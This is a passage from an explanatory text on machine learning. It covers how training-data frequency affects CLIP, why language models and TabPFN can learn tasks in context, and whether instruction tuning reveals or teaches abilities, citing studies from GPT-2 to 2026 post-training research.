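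In practice, models receive a description of the task, which can leave out necessary information. McDermott and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 7 days or within 30. A patient who returns on day 20 should get a different answer for each task, but if the user describes both as "predict readmission", the model receives the same input. They prove that the total error can't be lower than the error this ambiguity causes. CLIP has the same problem with the word "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

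A user can also specify the task after the model has run. Some models of medical records receive only a patient's history and generate many possible futures. A separate program then counts how many of those futures include a readmission within 30 days. The model doesn't need to process language, but someone has to write the program, and the program has to be able to find the answer in the model's output, which it can't do with a list of 768 unnamed features.

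### How often must a concept appear?

If users can describe any category in words, CLIP might seem able to recognise anything. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tested this by counting how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data of CLIP models and image generators. They counted an example only when both the image and its caption contained the concept. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count $n$:

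$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

If $b$ is 10 points, raising accuracy from 40 to 60 per cent would take 100 times as many examples, and raising it from 40 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as many.

The pattern held when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets, and it also appeared in models trained on synthetic images and captions. The researchers then collected photographs of 290 rare concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models were up to 20 points less accurate on these than on ImageNet. Rarity may not be the only reason, since many of the rare concepts are species that look much like their relatives. The drop was smaller for larger models, which gained about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for every point they gained on ImageNet.

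Later work supports a causal link. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) sampled rare concepts more often during training. The resulting model did better on them than a baseline trained on twice as many examples in total, and it lost almost nothing on common concepts. However, the logarithmic rule was only approximate, as some common categories also had low accuracy.

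Models can handle some combinations of concepts that were missing from their training data. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on objects that had never appeared together in training and found that how often each object had appeared predicted CLIP's performance. But models do better on familiar combinations. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that accuracy on synthetic images was 18 points higher for concepts that often shared a caption than for concepts that rarely did.

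Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP's results don't amount to zero-shot generalisation. If a model has learned from thousands of captioned images of dogs, recognising dogs in another dataset is zero-shot only in the sense that the data is new. CLIP's text encoder lets users choose among the concepts that the captions covered and, to some extent, combine them.

For a rare concept, labelling a few examples may take less work than collecting far more captions. Radford and colleagues found that a probe trained on CLIP's features with just one labelled example per category beat CLIP's zero-shot classifier on two datasets, one of flower species and one of satellite images.

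## Why can language models do new tasks from text alone?

A language model takes text as input and produces text, so a user can put a task description, the input and a few solved examples into one string and let the model continue it. An image encoder takes only an image, so the user can't tell it which task to do. Web text also contains many translations, summaries and questions with answers, and a model must learn something about how people do these tasks to predict that text well.

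Experiments suggest that the training objective only partly explains why language models can do new tasks from text alone. Next-token prediction, which is used to train GPT models, makes a model easy to prompt straight after pre-training. But BERT-type models, which are trained to fill in masked words, can also learn from examples in their input. So can TabPFN, a model trained on artificial tables instead of text.

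### The task as part of the text

As with images, a system for many tasks has to receive the task along with the input. Developers often handled this by giving each task its own part of the network. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GPT-2, pointed out that language makes this unnecessary, since the task can be written in words along with the input and the output.

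Take the string "Translate to French: cheese = fromage". The next-token loss on this string splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(\text{task, input, answer}) = -\log p(\text{task, input}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{task, input})$$

The last term is the loss that a supervised translation model would minimise. A model with the lowest possible loss on all such strings therefore has the lowest possible translation loss, even though its training didn't mark which words were the answer. In practice, training may stop well before the loss gets that low. In early experiments, the GPT-2 team found that large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

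The argument also requires the training data to contain such strings. GPT-2's training data came from 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text, collected by following links that Reddit users had rated well. Some of the pages contained translations that people had written in passing. In one, a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and says that the French "parfum" is somewhat better. In another, a politician's remark in French is followed by "which translates as" and an English version.

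GPT-2 could translate some French despite seeing very little of it in training. The team had tried to remove non-English pages, and a language detector found only 10 megabytes of French, 0.025 per cent of the training text. Yet after a few example pairs in its input, GPT-2 scored 11.5 when translating French into English on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. That beat several systems built to learn translation without paired sentences, although the best of those scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary.

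Radford and colleagues prompted GPT-2 to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" after each one, because people online often write this before a short version of a long text. The summaries scored 21.4 on average for overlap with human ones, compared with 15.0 without the cue. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. The cue clearly changed GPT-2's output, but the summaries were barely useful, and the team judged the model's zero-shot performance "far from use-able" in practice.

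### From BERT and GPT-1 to GPT-3

A year earlier, language models had needed fine-tuning, as image encoders did. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained it to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, then added a linear layer and fine-tuned the whole model separately for each task. The fine-tuned models set records on 9 of 12 datasets. Without pre-training, the same network's average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

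*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) followed the same plan but used masked prediction for pretraining. It added one output layer per task and set records on eleven tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, BERT scored 80.5 and GPT-1 scored 72.8.

GPT-1 already had a limited ability to do tasks without fine-tuning. To judge whether a sentence was favourable, its developers added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". Methods like this worked steadily better as pre-training went on, although no one was training the model to judge sentences.

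GPT-3, released in 2020, had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2. The table compares some of the results Brown and colleagues reported with those of the best fine-tuned systems they listed.

| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples | Fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| Questions in a conversation about a text | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
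| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 84.6 |
| High-school reading exams | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

On trivia, GPT-3 beat a fine-tuned system that could also look up documents. On the reading exams, it scored about half as high as the best fine-tuned model. The translation result probably makes GPT-3 look better than it should, since Brown and colleagues doubted that 35.0 was the best supervised score. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned model.

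LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, shows how examples can help. Without them, a language model can't tell that the next word must end the passage, so it may choose a word that only continues the sentence. GPT-3 scored 76.2 per cent without examples, 72.5 per cent with one, and 86.4 per cent with several, laid out as fill-in-the-blank sentences. Brown and colleagues suggest that the model needed several examples to recognise the pattern.

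GPT-3 did no better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. One possible reason is that it processes text from left to right, so its representation of the first sentence can't take the second into account. BERT doesn't have this limitation because it is bidirectional, meaning it uses the text on both sides of a word. Brown and colleagues suggested building a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size, or making bidirectional models work without fine-tuning.

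### Comparing the objectives directly

GPT-3 and BERT differ in size and data as well as objective. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reports a more controlled comparison of six models, each trained on the same 168 billion tokens of web text with about the same amount of computation.

They used three architectures. In a causal decoder, which the GPT models use, each token can draw only on earlier tokens. A non-causal decoder processes the prompt in both directions and then writes its answer from left to right. An encoder-decoder does the same but has a separate network for the prompt. The decoders had 4.8 billion weights and the encoder-decoders had 11 billion, because an encoder-decoder uses only about half its weights on each token.

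For each of the three architectures, Wang and colleagues trained one model on next-token prediction and another on masked prediction, in which the model writes out missing spans of about three tokens. For the two architectures that process prompts in both directions, next-token prediction meant predicting the rest of a text after an opening of random length. They then put all six models through multitask fine-tuning, a form of instruction tuning, with tasks used to fine-tune an earlier model, T0.

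The first test, EAI-Eval, covers about 30 datasets with one prompt each. The second, T0-Eval, covers 11 datasets with several prompts each. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Architecture | Objective | EAI-Eval, pre-training only | EAI-Eval, after multitask fine-tuning | T0-Eval, after multitask fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | Next token | 44.2 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
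| Causal decoder | Masked | 37.8* | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Non-causal decoder | Next token | 43.5 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Non-causal decoder | Masked | 37.7* | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | Next token | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Encoder-decoder | Masked | 34.6* | 51.3 | 60.6 |
| Random guessing | | 32.9 | 32.9 | 41.7 |

Figures with an asterisk come from halfway through pre-training, when the matching next-token models scored 42.4, 42.2 and 39.6.

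Right after pre-training, the causal decoder trained on next-token prediction performed best, and the masked models were not far above guessing. On T0-Eval, even the next-token models were at or close to chance at this stage, with the best scoring 42.4. After multitask fine-tuning, the masked encoder-decoder led instead on both tests, beating the next-best model by 5.4 points on T0-Eval.

After multitask fine-tuning, masked prediction gave better results only in the two architectures that process the prompt in both directions. In the causal decoder, next-token prediction was still better on both tests. The better objective therefore depends on the architecture as well as on the later training.

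The size of the advantage also depends on the test. The masked encoder-decoder led the next-token causal decoder by 9.2 points on T0-Eval but only 0.9 on EAI-Eval. The GPT-3 team wrote many of the EAI-Eval prompts by hand to resemble ordinary text for the model to continue. When Wang and colleagues used the same style of prompt for both sets of tasks, they found that the choice of tasks explained more of the difference than the wording did. LAMBADA, a next-word prediction task, strongly favoured the causal decoder.

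The comparison isn't perfectly even. Next-token prediction trains the causal decoder on every token, while masked prediction computes a loss on only about 18 per cent of them. Three of the EAI-Eval datasets were also in the fine-tuning data. But the masked encoder-decoder's lead on T0-Eval is large and held at every stage of pre-training that the team tested.

Training a model on masked prediction also helps it learn next-token prediction, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues took a masked non-causal decoder, switched it to left-to-right processing and trained it on next-token prediction. It needed a further 105 billion tokens to match a causal decoder trained from scratch on 168 billion. Switching a model from next-token to masked prediction took only 30 per cent of the tokens needed from scratch. The size of the masked model's head start suggests that next-token prediction is not the only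 objective that teaches the skills behind zero-shot use.

### BERT-type models can learn in context

Wang and colleagues left out encoder-only models like BERT. Such a model normally returns as many tokens as it receives, so it has no obvious way to write an answer. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, found a way to make an encoder-only model write answers without further training.

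The method puts a masked position after the prompt, lets the model fill it in, and repeats. This fails if there is only one masked position before the end-of-text marker. The model learned from complete texts that end with this marker, so it tends to predict a full stop. Samuel added two more masked positions after the first, which leaves room for the text to continue.

Masked models also need a correction when they choose between given answers. The usual way to score a text with a masked model is to hide one token at a time and leave the rest visible, so the model can easily guess a hidden piece of a long word from the other pieces. This method scored "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" as about ten million times as likely as "super". Samuel reduced the problem by also hiding the two tokens after the one being scored.

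The test compared DeBERTa, an improved version of BERT with 1.5 billion weights, to a GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion. Both received several solved examples.

| Group of tasks | DeBERTa | GPT-3, similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 69.6 | 60.0 |
| Completing texts and resolving pronouns | 75.4 | 64.8 |
| Translation | 15.0 | 24.9 |
| Factual and commonsense questions | 36.3 | 40.3 |

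DeBERTa used the examples, since its average translation score was only 1.3 without any. With one example per task on SuperGLUE, it scored 68.4, nearly matching the full GPT-3, which scored 68.9 with more than 100 times as many weights. DeBERTa did worst at recalling facts. Samuel's explanation is that a masked model can often find a missing fact elsewhere in the text during training, so it has less need to store the fact in its weights.

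The two models' training differed in other ways. DeBERTa was trained with more than three times as much computation, which may have helped it, but on a smaller, English text collection, which probably hurt its translation. Fine-tuning DeBERTa also still beat prompting it by more than 20 points on SuperGLUE. This comparison can't be used to rank the training objectives, but it does show that in-context learning doesn't require next-token training.

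Small models may work better when trained on both objectives than on either alone. In *GPT or BERT* (2024), small models trained on both beat a baseline of always giving the most common answer by 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points when run from left to right with examples in the prompt. Models trained on only one objective scored below that baseline.

Theory also suggests that next-token prediction and masked prediction should give similar results, because both reward the model for working out a task from solved examples. Suppose a training sequence contains four solved examples of a task. Next-token prediction trains the model to answer the second from the first, the third from the first two, and the fourth from the first three. Masked prediction can train it to answer each one from the other three.

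Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed this idealised setting in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*. They proved upper bounds on the error in new tasks that shrink at the same rate for the causal and masked objectives. If the new tasks differ from those in pre-training, the bound gains a term that grows with the distance between the two collections of tasks. Matching rates don't prove equal performance, but in experiments with simple mathematical functions, a masked transformer did about as well as a GPT-2-style one.

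### Examples as evidence about a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, explained how ordinary text could teach a model to use examples. A document usually keeps to one subject and style. To predict its later words, a model has to infer from the earlier ones what kind of document it is. Given a prompt with several solved examples, the model can infer what they have in common in the same way.

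In this account, the model spreads its belief over possible hidden tasks $c$ and averages their predictions:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c p(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt}) \; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

Only the probabilities of the tasks change as the prompt gets longer.

For example, suppose the intended task has a probability of 1 per cent before any examples, and each example is ten times as likely under that task as under the alternatives. After $n$ examples, the odds in its favour are

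$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 10^n$$

| Examples | Odds | Probability of the intended task (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 50.3 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 91.0 |
| 4 | 101 | 99.0 |

An instruction can replace several examples. If its wording is 1,000 times as likely under the intended task as under the others, the instruction alone raises the probability of the intended task from 1 to 91 per cent, just as three examples did. Adding one example raises it to 99 per cent.

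Rarer tasks need more evidence, but not much more. If the intended task's initial probability is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100, raising it to 91 per cent takes six examples instead of three. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a related bound for a model that combines $N$ components. The error is at most $\log(N)/\tau$ for a context of length $\tau$, so a thousandfold increase in $N$ adds only about 7 to the numerator.

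Xie and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, on artificial text with known hidden concepts. Both kinds learned in context and reproduced some quirks of large models. The order of the examples affected the results, and a prompt with no examples sometimes worked better than one with a few. Similarly, GPT-3 scored lower on LAMBADA with one example than with none.

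The Bayesian formula describes a model's behavior but not the mechanism behind it. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, looked for internal vectors that could transfer a task from one copy of a model to another, even without the full prompt. These vectors did reflect more evidence as the number of examples grew, but they became usable only at certain tokens, while simpler information about the type of task was present throughout. The model doesn't seem to keep a single, steadily improving estimate of the task, though the worked example might suggest that it does.

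### What the training data must contain

Two lines of research examine which kinds of training data produce in-context learning. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites both as evidence that how much a model relies on stored knowledge versus information in the prompt depends on its training.

Chan and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. In-context learning appeared when the data were bursty and had a long tail. Bursty data repeat an item several times close together, as a news story repeats a person's name. A long tail means that most items are rare overall. The model has few chances to store a rare item's label in its weights, but if the item has just appeared with its label, copying the label from the context reduces the loss. Ordinary text has both properties, unlike a standard set of labelled photographs, which has the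 same number of pictures in each category and presents them in random order.

Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks in a model's training data. Each task was a linear rule, and the model had to predict the next output from a sequence of inputs and outputs that followed the rule. When the training data contained only a few rules, the model treated each new sequence as if it followed one of them. Above a threshold number of rules, the model could fit new ones about as well as a standard statistical method.

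The second result qualifies the Bayesian account. A model that only chooses among its training tasks can't solve a new one, but a model trained on enough different tasks can learn a method that works for a whole family of them. The new tasks still came from a familiar family, since their rules were linear like those in training.

### Finding a known task or learning a new one

Min and colleagues (2022) gave language models examples with randomly chosen labels, and *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* notes that such examples can still improve performance. Wrong labels should do serious harm if a model learns the task from its examples, but they might matter less because the texts, the format and the list of possible answers already reveal the task.

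The worked example can show how this might happen. Suppose the text and format of each example favour the intended task by 5 to 1. A correct label doubles this to 10 to 1, and a wrong label halves it to 2.5 to 1. With six examples, three of them wrong, the odds are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 10^3 \times 2.5^3 \approx 158$$

which is still a probability of 99.4 per cent. The model would then solve the task using what it learned in pre-training, despite the mistakes in the prompt.

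This can't be the full explanation, because models can also follow labels that contradict what they learned earlier. In a reply to Min and colleagues, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels instead of making them random, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa. Larger models tended to adopt the reversed meaning, while smaller ones kept to the usual one. Random labels follow no rule, so they can't show whether a model can learn one. Later studies used number-prediction tasks and secret codes that replace one symbol with another. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* concludes from this work that models can combine solutions they have stored with solutions they work out from the context.

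GPT-3's results on letter puzzles support the same conclusion. Brown and colleagues inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked the model for the original. It solved 8.3 per cent of the puzzles without examples, 45.4 per cent with one and 67.2 per cent with many. They argue that the model learned the task from the prompt, because it rarely succeeded with only an instruction and such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web. But removing the inserted characters is a simple edit, and the examples may only have shown the model which edit to apply.

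Examples in the prompt don't help if the model lacks a procedure for doing the task. GPT-3 scored below 0.5 per cent at restoring words spelled backwards, however many examples it received. Part of the difficulty is that it processes text in chunks that are often whole words, so it doesn't receive the letters separately.

Brown and colleagues describe a range of cases between recognising a task and learning one from scratch. A model may have trained on the same task, on that task in another format, or only on skills that it must now combine. They think the ability to translate must come from pre-training, while using a made-up word after one definition is more likely to involve new learning. Where a model falls in this range can therefore vary by task.

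*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models on new meanings that existed only in the prompt. Openly available models often encoded these meanings internally but had trouble using them to predict the next token or do a further task. Even the best commercial reasoning models in the study could not use the new meanings reliably. Similarly, a frozen image encoder's features can contain a distinction that the model has no way of using.

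*CL-bench* (2026) tests something closer to office work. Its 1,899 tasks require knowledge absent from pre-training, which the model must learn from 500 supplied contexts. In February 2026, the best model in the study, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks. Newer models may do much better. GPT-5.1 may still have learned something from the context in the tasks it failed, since solving a task can require finding the right information, understanding it and applying it without a mistake.

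### In-context learning from tables

TabPFN makes predictions from tables, such as whether a patient has a disease given a row of test results. The user supplies rows with known answers and one or more rows without them. A transformer processes all the rows together and predicts the missing answers in a single pass. Like GPT-3 when its prompt includes solved examples, it uses the known answers without changing its weights.

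Its training data contain no language. *TabClustPFN* (2026), which adapts the idea to clustering, describes how TabPFN's developers generated about 130 million artificial datasets. Each comes from a structural causal model, a set of equations in which some quantities determine others with some random noise. The developers split each dataset into rows with visible answers and rows with hidden ones, then trained the transformer to predict the hidden answers:

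$$L = -\log p(y_{\text{hidden}} \mid x_{\text{hidden}}, \text{rows with answers})$$

Nobody had to label the data, because the equations produce the answers. Each training step is a complete small supervised task, unlike the self-supervised training of MAE or BERT, so the model practises exactly what users will ask it to do. The 130 million different datasets also provide the variety that Raventós and colleagues found necessary in their experiments. Language models get a less orderly version of the same training from web text.

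Tables are also like text in that the inputs and the answer have the same format. Any column can serve as the answer, with the others as inputs. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes how TabPFN can generate whole rows by predicting one column at a time, with the earlier columns as context. A language model writes a sentence the same way, except that TabPFN infers the relationships between columns from the user's table.

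Table size is a practical limit. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the original TabPFN handled at most 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical columns. *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets* (2025) describes a later version as suited to tables of up to 10,000 rows. The computation needed for attention between rows grows with the square of the number of rows, so ten times as many rows require about 100 times as much. TabICL, a related model with a more efficient design, can process 500,000 rows.

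Training on artificial data is enough to produce in-context learning, but real data can improve it. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued training the second version of TabPFN on real tables, and the new model did better than the original on 29 small datasets. Researchers have also applied in-context learning to forecasting and brain recordings.

TabPFN handles a much narrower range of tasks than a language model, because it can only fill in a column of a table. It also cannot take instructions. To get predictions of readmission within 30 days, a hospital must supply records of past patients that show whether each was readmitted in that time. The hospital therefore still needs labelled data, though it does not have to train the model on them.

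## Does instruction tuning reveal abilities or teach them?

Instruction tuning can both reveal abilities and teach them. Adding about 500 bytes of well-chosen information to a base model can bring out maths skills it already has, and a few examples in the prompt sometimes work as well as tuning. But supervised training on millions of worked answers can turn a network with random weights into a fairly strong maths or coding model. Developers now train chat assistants on that larger scale, which makes it hard to tell where a given ability came from.

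### What one training item does

A training item consists of an instruction, usually an input, and an answer. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, give the instruction "Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative?" Suppose the review is "A dull film with one good scene" and the answer is "negative". The loss is the next-token loss, counted only on the tokens $y_t$ of the answer:

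$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid \text{instruction, input}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose also that each answer is a single token, and that the base model gives "negative" a probability of 20 per cent and "positive" 5 per cent. The other 75 per cent goes to text that doesn't answer the question, such as a second review. The loss then has two parts:

$$-\log 0.20 = -\log 0.25 - \log 0.80 \approx 1.39 + 0.22$$

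The first part is large because the model rarely gives either of the permitted answers. The second part is small because, when it does give one, it is right 80 per cent of the time. Tuning could remove the first part, raising the chance of a correct answer from 20 to 80 per cent, without making the model any better at telling good reviews from bad ones. This would count as revealing an ability, since teaching one would also have to reduce the second part.

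### FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT

The first large studies tested instruction-tuned models on types of task that the tuning had left out. Wei and colleagues made FLAN by tuning a Google language model with 137 billion weights on 62 datasets, with about ten differently worded instructions for each. They grouped the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and left a whole cluster out of the tuning before testing on it. When they tested whether FLAN could judge if one sentence follows from another, they also left out the paraphrase datasets, which are similar.

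FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples. That count slightly favours FLAN, because Wei and colleagues used labelled data to choose its best prompt wording where they could. Comparing FLAN with its base model is a better test of what tuning does. The table gives accuracy in per cent, or BLEU scores for translation, with FLAN's results averaged over several prompt wordings.

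| Task | Base model, no examples | Base model, several examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| Romanian to English | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |
| Does one text follow from another? (ANLI, round 1) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

Without examples in its prompt, the base model did no better than guessing on film reviews, but with five it matched FLAN. Translation shows the same pattern. The base model could already do these tasks, and instruction tuning removed the need for examples.

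On ANLI, where guessing would score 33.3, examples in the prompt didn't help, but tuning on other tasks did. The difference was larger on CosmosQA, a set of questions about everyday situations described in a text. The base model scored 33.8 with five examples, and FLAN scored 58.4 with none. Tuning may have taught FLAN something general about comparing texts, or a handful of examples may be a poor way to bring out a skill the base model already had.

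Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that already looked like pre-training text. On seven tests of common sense and pronoun resolution, many of them written as unfinished sentences, FLAN beat its base model on only three. This favours the view that tuning mostly reveals abilities, since a model can continue a sentence without learning to follow instructions.

The instructions also mattered, because practice on many tasks was not enough without them. Wei and colleagues trained another model on the same tasks with the instructions removed, leaving only inputs and answers. When given instructions at test time, this model averaged 37.3 on four held-out clusters, compared with 55.2 for FLAN.

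Instruction tuning improved results on unseen tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion weights but worsened them for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 tasks uses up a small model's capacity.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) found gains in much smaller models. Its main model, T0, has 11 billion weights, and a 3-billion-weight version also improved. T0 was trained on 39 datasets, with four kinds of task held out entirely: inference between sentences, pronoun resolution, sentence completion and deciding which sense of a word is meant. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth as many weights.

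Webson and colleagues offer two reasons why T0 improved at a size where FLAN got worse. T0 is an encoder-decoder first trained with masked prediction, and Wang and colleagues later found that this combination gained the most from multitask tuning. T0's instructions were also more varied, because 36 volunteers contributed them. One instruction was to help a website administrator decide whether to merge two questions.

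Training on varied instructions may also make a model less sensitive to wording. When Webson and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten differently worded prompts for one inference dataset, nine produced scores close to chance. A low zero-shot score may therefore reflect the prompt's wording more than a missing ability.

OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 to handle the kinds of requests its customers actually make. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 was trained on them by supervised learning, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and a second network learned to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts trained the model to produce outputs that the second network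 scored highly.

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. In 85 per cent of comparisons, contractors preferred its output to GPT-3's. The figure was 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Such a small model is unlikely to contain more knowledge than GPT-3, so its advantage probably came largely from following the instructions in the prompt.

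InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in its tuning data. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting. Instruction tuning had made skills from pre-training easier to use, even on tasks it barely covered.

### The case for revealing: a thousand examples, or none

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed that a language model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to answer in. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their evidence was LIMA, a model that became good at following instructions after tuning on only 1,000 examples.

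Others used even less supervision. Lin and colleagues got base models to follow instructions without further training by using a prompt with an explanation and a few examples. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) tuned models on answers alone, and the models still learned to follow instructions. That training can't have taught the link between a request and its answer, because its data never paired the two. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, discusses reasoning learned from few samples and treats pre-training as the foundation of a model's capability.

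Few examples, few trained weights and short prompts are hard to compare. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale by measuring the length of a computer program. Given a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity of reaching a score $\delta$ on task $T$ is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score of } P \text{ using } \theta \ge \delta\}$$

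The program $P$ may contain a prompt, a set of training examples or some extra weights. It is short if its contents compress to few bits. The hypothesis is that, with a pre-trained model, short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

On their own, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of GSM8K's school maths problems. Adding a 4,358-bit (545-byte) program raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2 per cent. Most of those bits encode a prompt or examples. The original text can be much longer than 545 bytes because the program compresses it using the model's own predictions, and text the model predicts well takes very little space.

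These lengths leave out the work of finding the program. A researcher might try hundreds of prompts on labelled data and count only the length of the best one, so a short program isn't necessarily easy for a user to write. But the result does show that most of what the model needs to reach 72 per cent is already in its weights.

The evidence is less one-sided at higher scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after post-training (all training that follows pre-training). The pre-trained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, scored at most 58.4 per cent on GSM8K with any adaptation they tried, and its score kept rising until the program was about 6 gigabytes long. The post-trained version reached 82.8 per cent. Post-trained models in general gained little from programs longer than about a kilobyte.

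Post-training thus allowed a much shorter program to reach good performance and also raised the best score by 24 points. Some of that increase may come from practice on GSM8K's training problems, which were in the post-training data. The researchers may also have missed a better way to adapt the base model, since no procedure can guarantee finding the shortest program.

The hypothesis is hard to refute partly because "superficial" is a matter of degree. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) argued against it by showing that scores keep improving with more tuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis is about reaching a high score, not the highest one, and they decline to set a threshold for the score or the program length. Without a threshold, the question becomes how much of an ability the model had before tuning.

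Tuning can also make an ability harder to use. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training changed how models read out information they still represented. In some models, including Gemma 3, less of that information was available at the position where the model gives its answer. An assistant can therefore fail a task that its base model had largely solved internally.

### The case for teaching: training without pre-training

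If tuning only revealed abilities, it should not help a network that has none. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, tested this by giving the same heavy supervised training to pre-trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) and to copies with random weights.

One set of models trained on 3.2 million maths questions with worked answers, and another on 2.6 million programming questions. Each run covered about 100 billion tokens. The developers of both datasets had removed questions that closely resembled the tests. A third group was first pre-trained briefly on 10 billion tokens of general text, less than a thousandth of the amount used to pre-train Qwen2.5.

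The table shows the percentage of problems that the 7-billion-parameter models solved on the first attempt. MATH-500 contains school problems, and the competition column averages scores from four contests.

| Model | MATH-500 | Competition maths | Programming (LiveCodeBench V6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, strict scoring | 4.2 | 0.2 | 12.6 |
| Base model, relaxed scoring | 61.8 | 4.8 | 13.3 |
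| Random weights, then supervised training | 79.5 | 27.1 | 42.9 |
| Brief pre-training, then supervised training | 88.0 | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| Full pre-training, then supervised training | 93.6 | 47.9 | 56.0 |

Models without pre-training outperform the base models at every size. Hassid and colleagues report that these models trail the fully pre-trained ones by 8 to 20 per cent, though for the 7-billion-weight models the gap reaches 24 points in one of the four comparisons. The gap is similar to the one in 2018, when removing pre-training lowered GPT-1's average score by about 15 points.

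The comparison with base models is the weaker part of the evidence. Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that tests without examples suit base models poorly. Under strict scoring, a maths answer counted only if the model put it in a box, as instructed. When a program instead searched the whole output for a final answer, the base model's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.2 to 61.8 per cent, and the lead of the model trained from random weights shrank from 75 points to 18. Examples in the prompt might have reduced the lead further, but the researchers didn't try them.

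Format explains much less of the difference on harder problems. In competition maths, relaxed scoring raised the base model's score to only 4.8 per cent, while the model trained from random weights solved 27.1 per cent. That model must have learned everything it could do, including how to write English, from supervised training.

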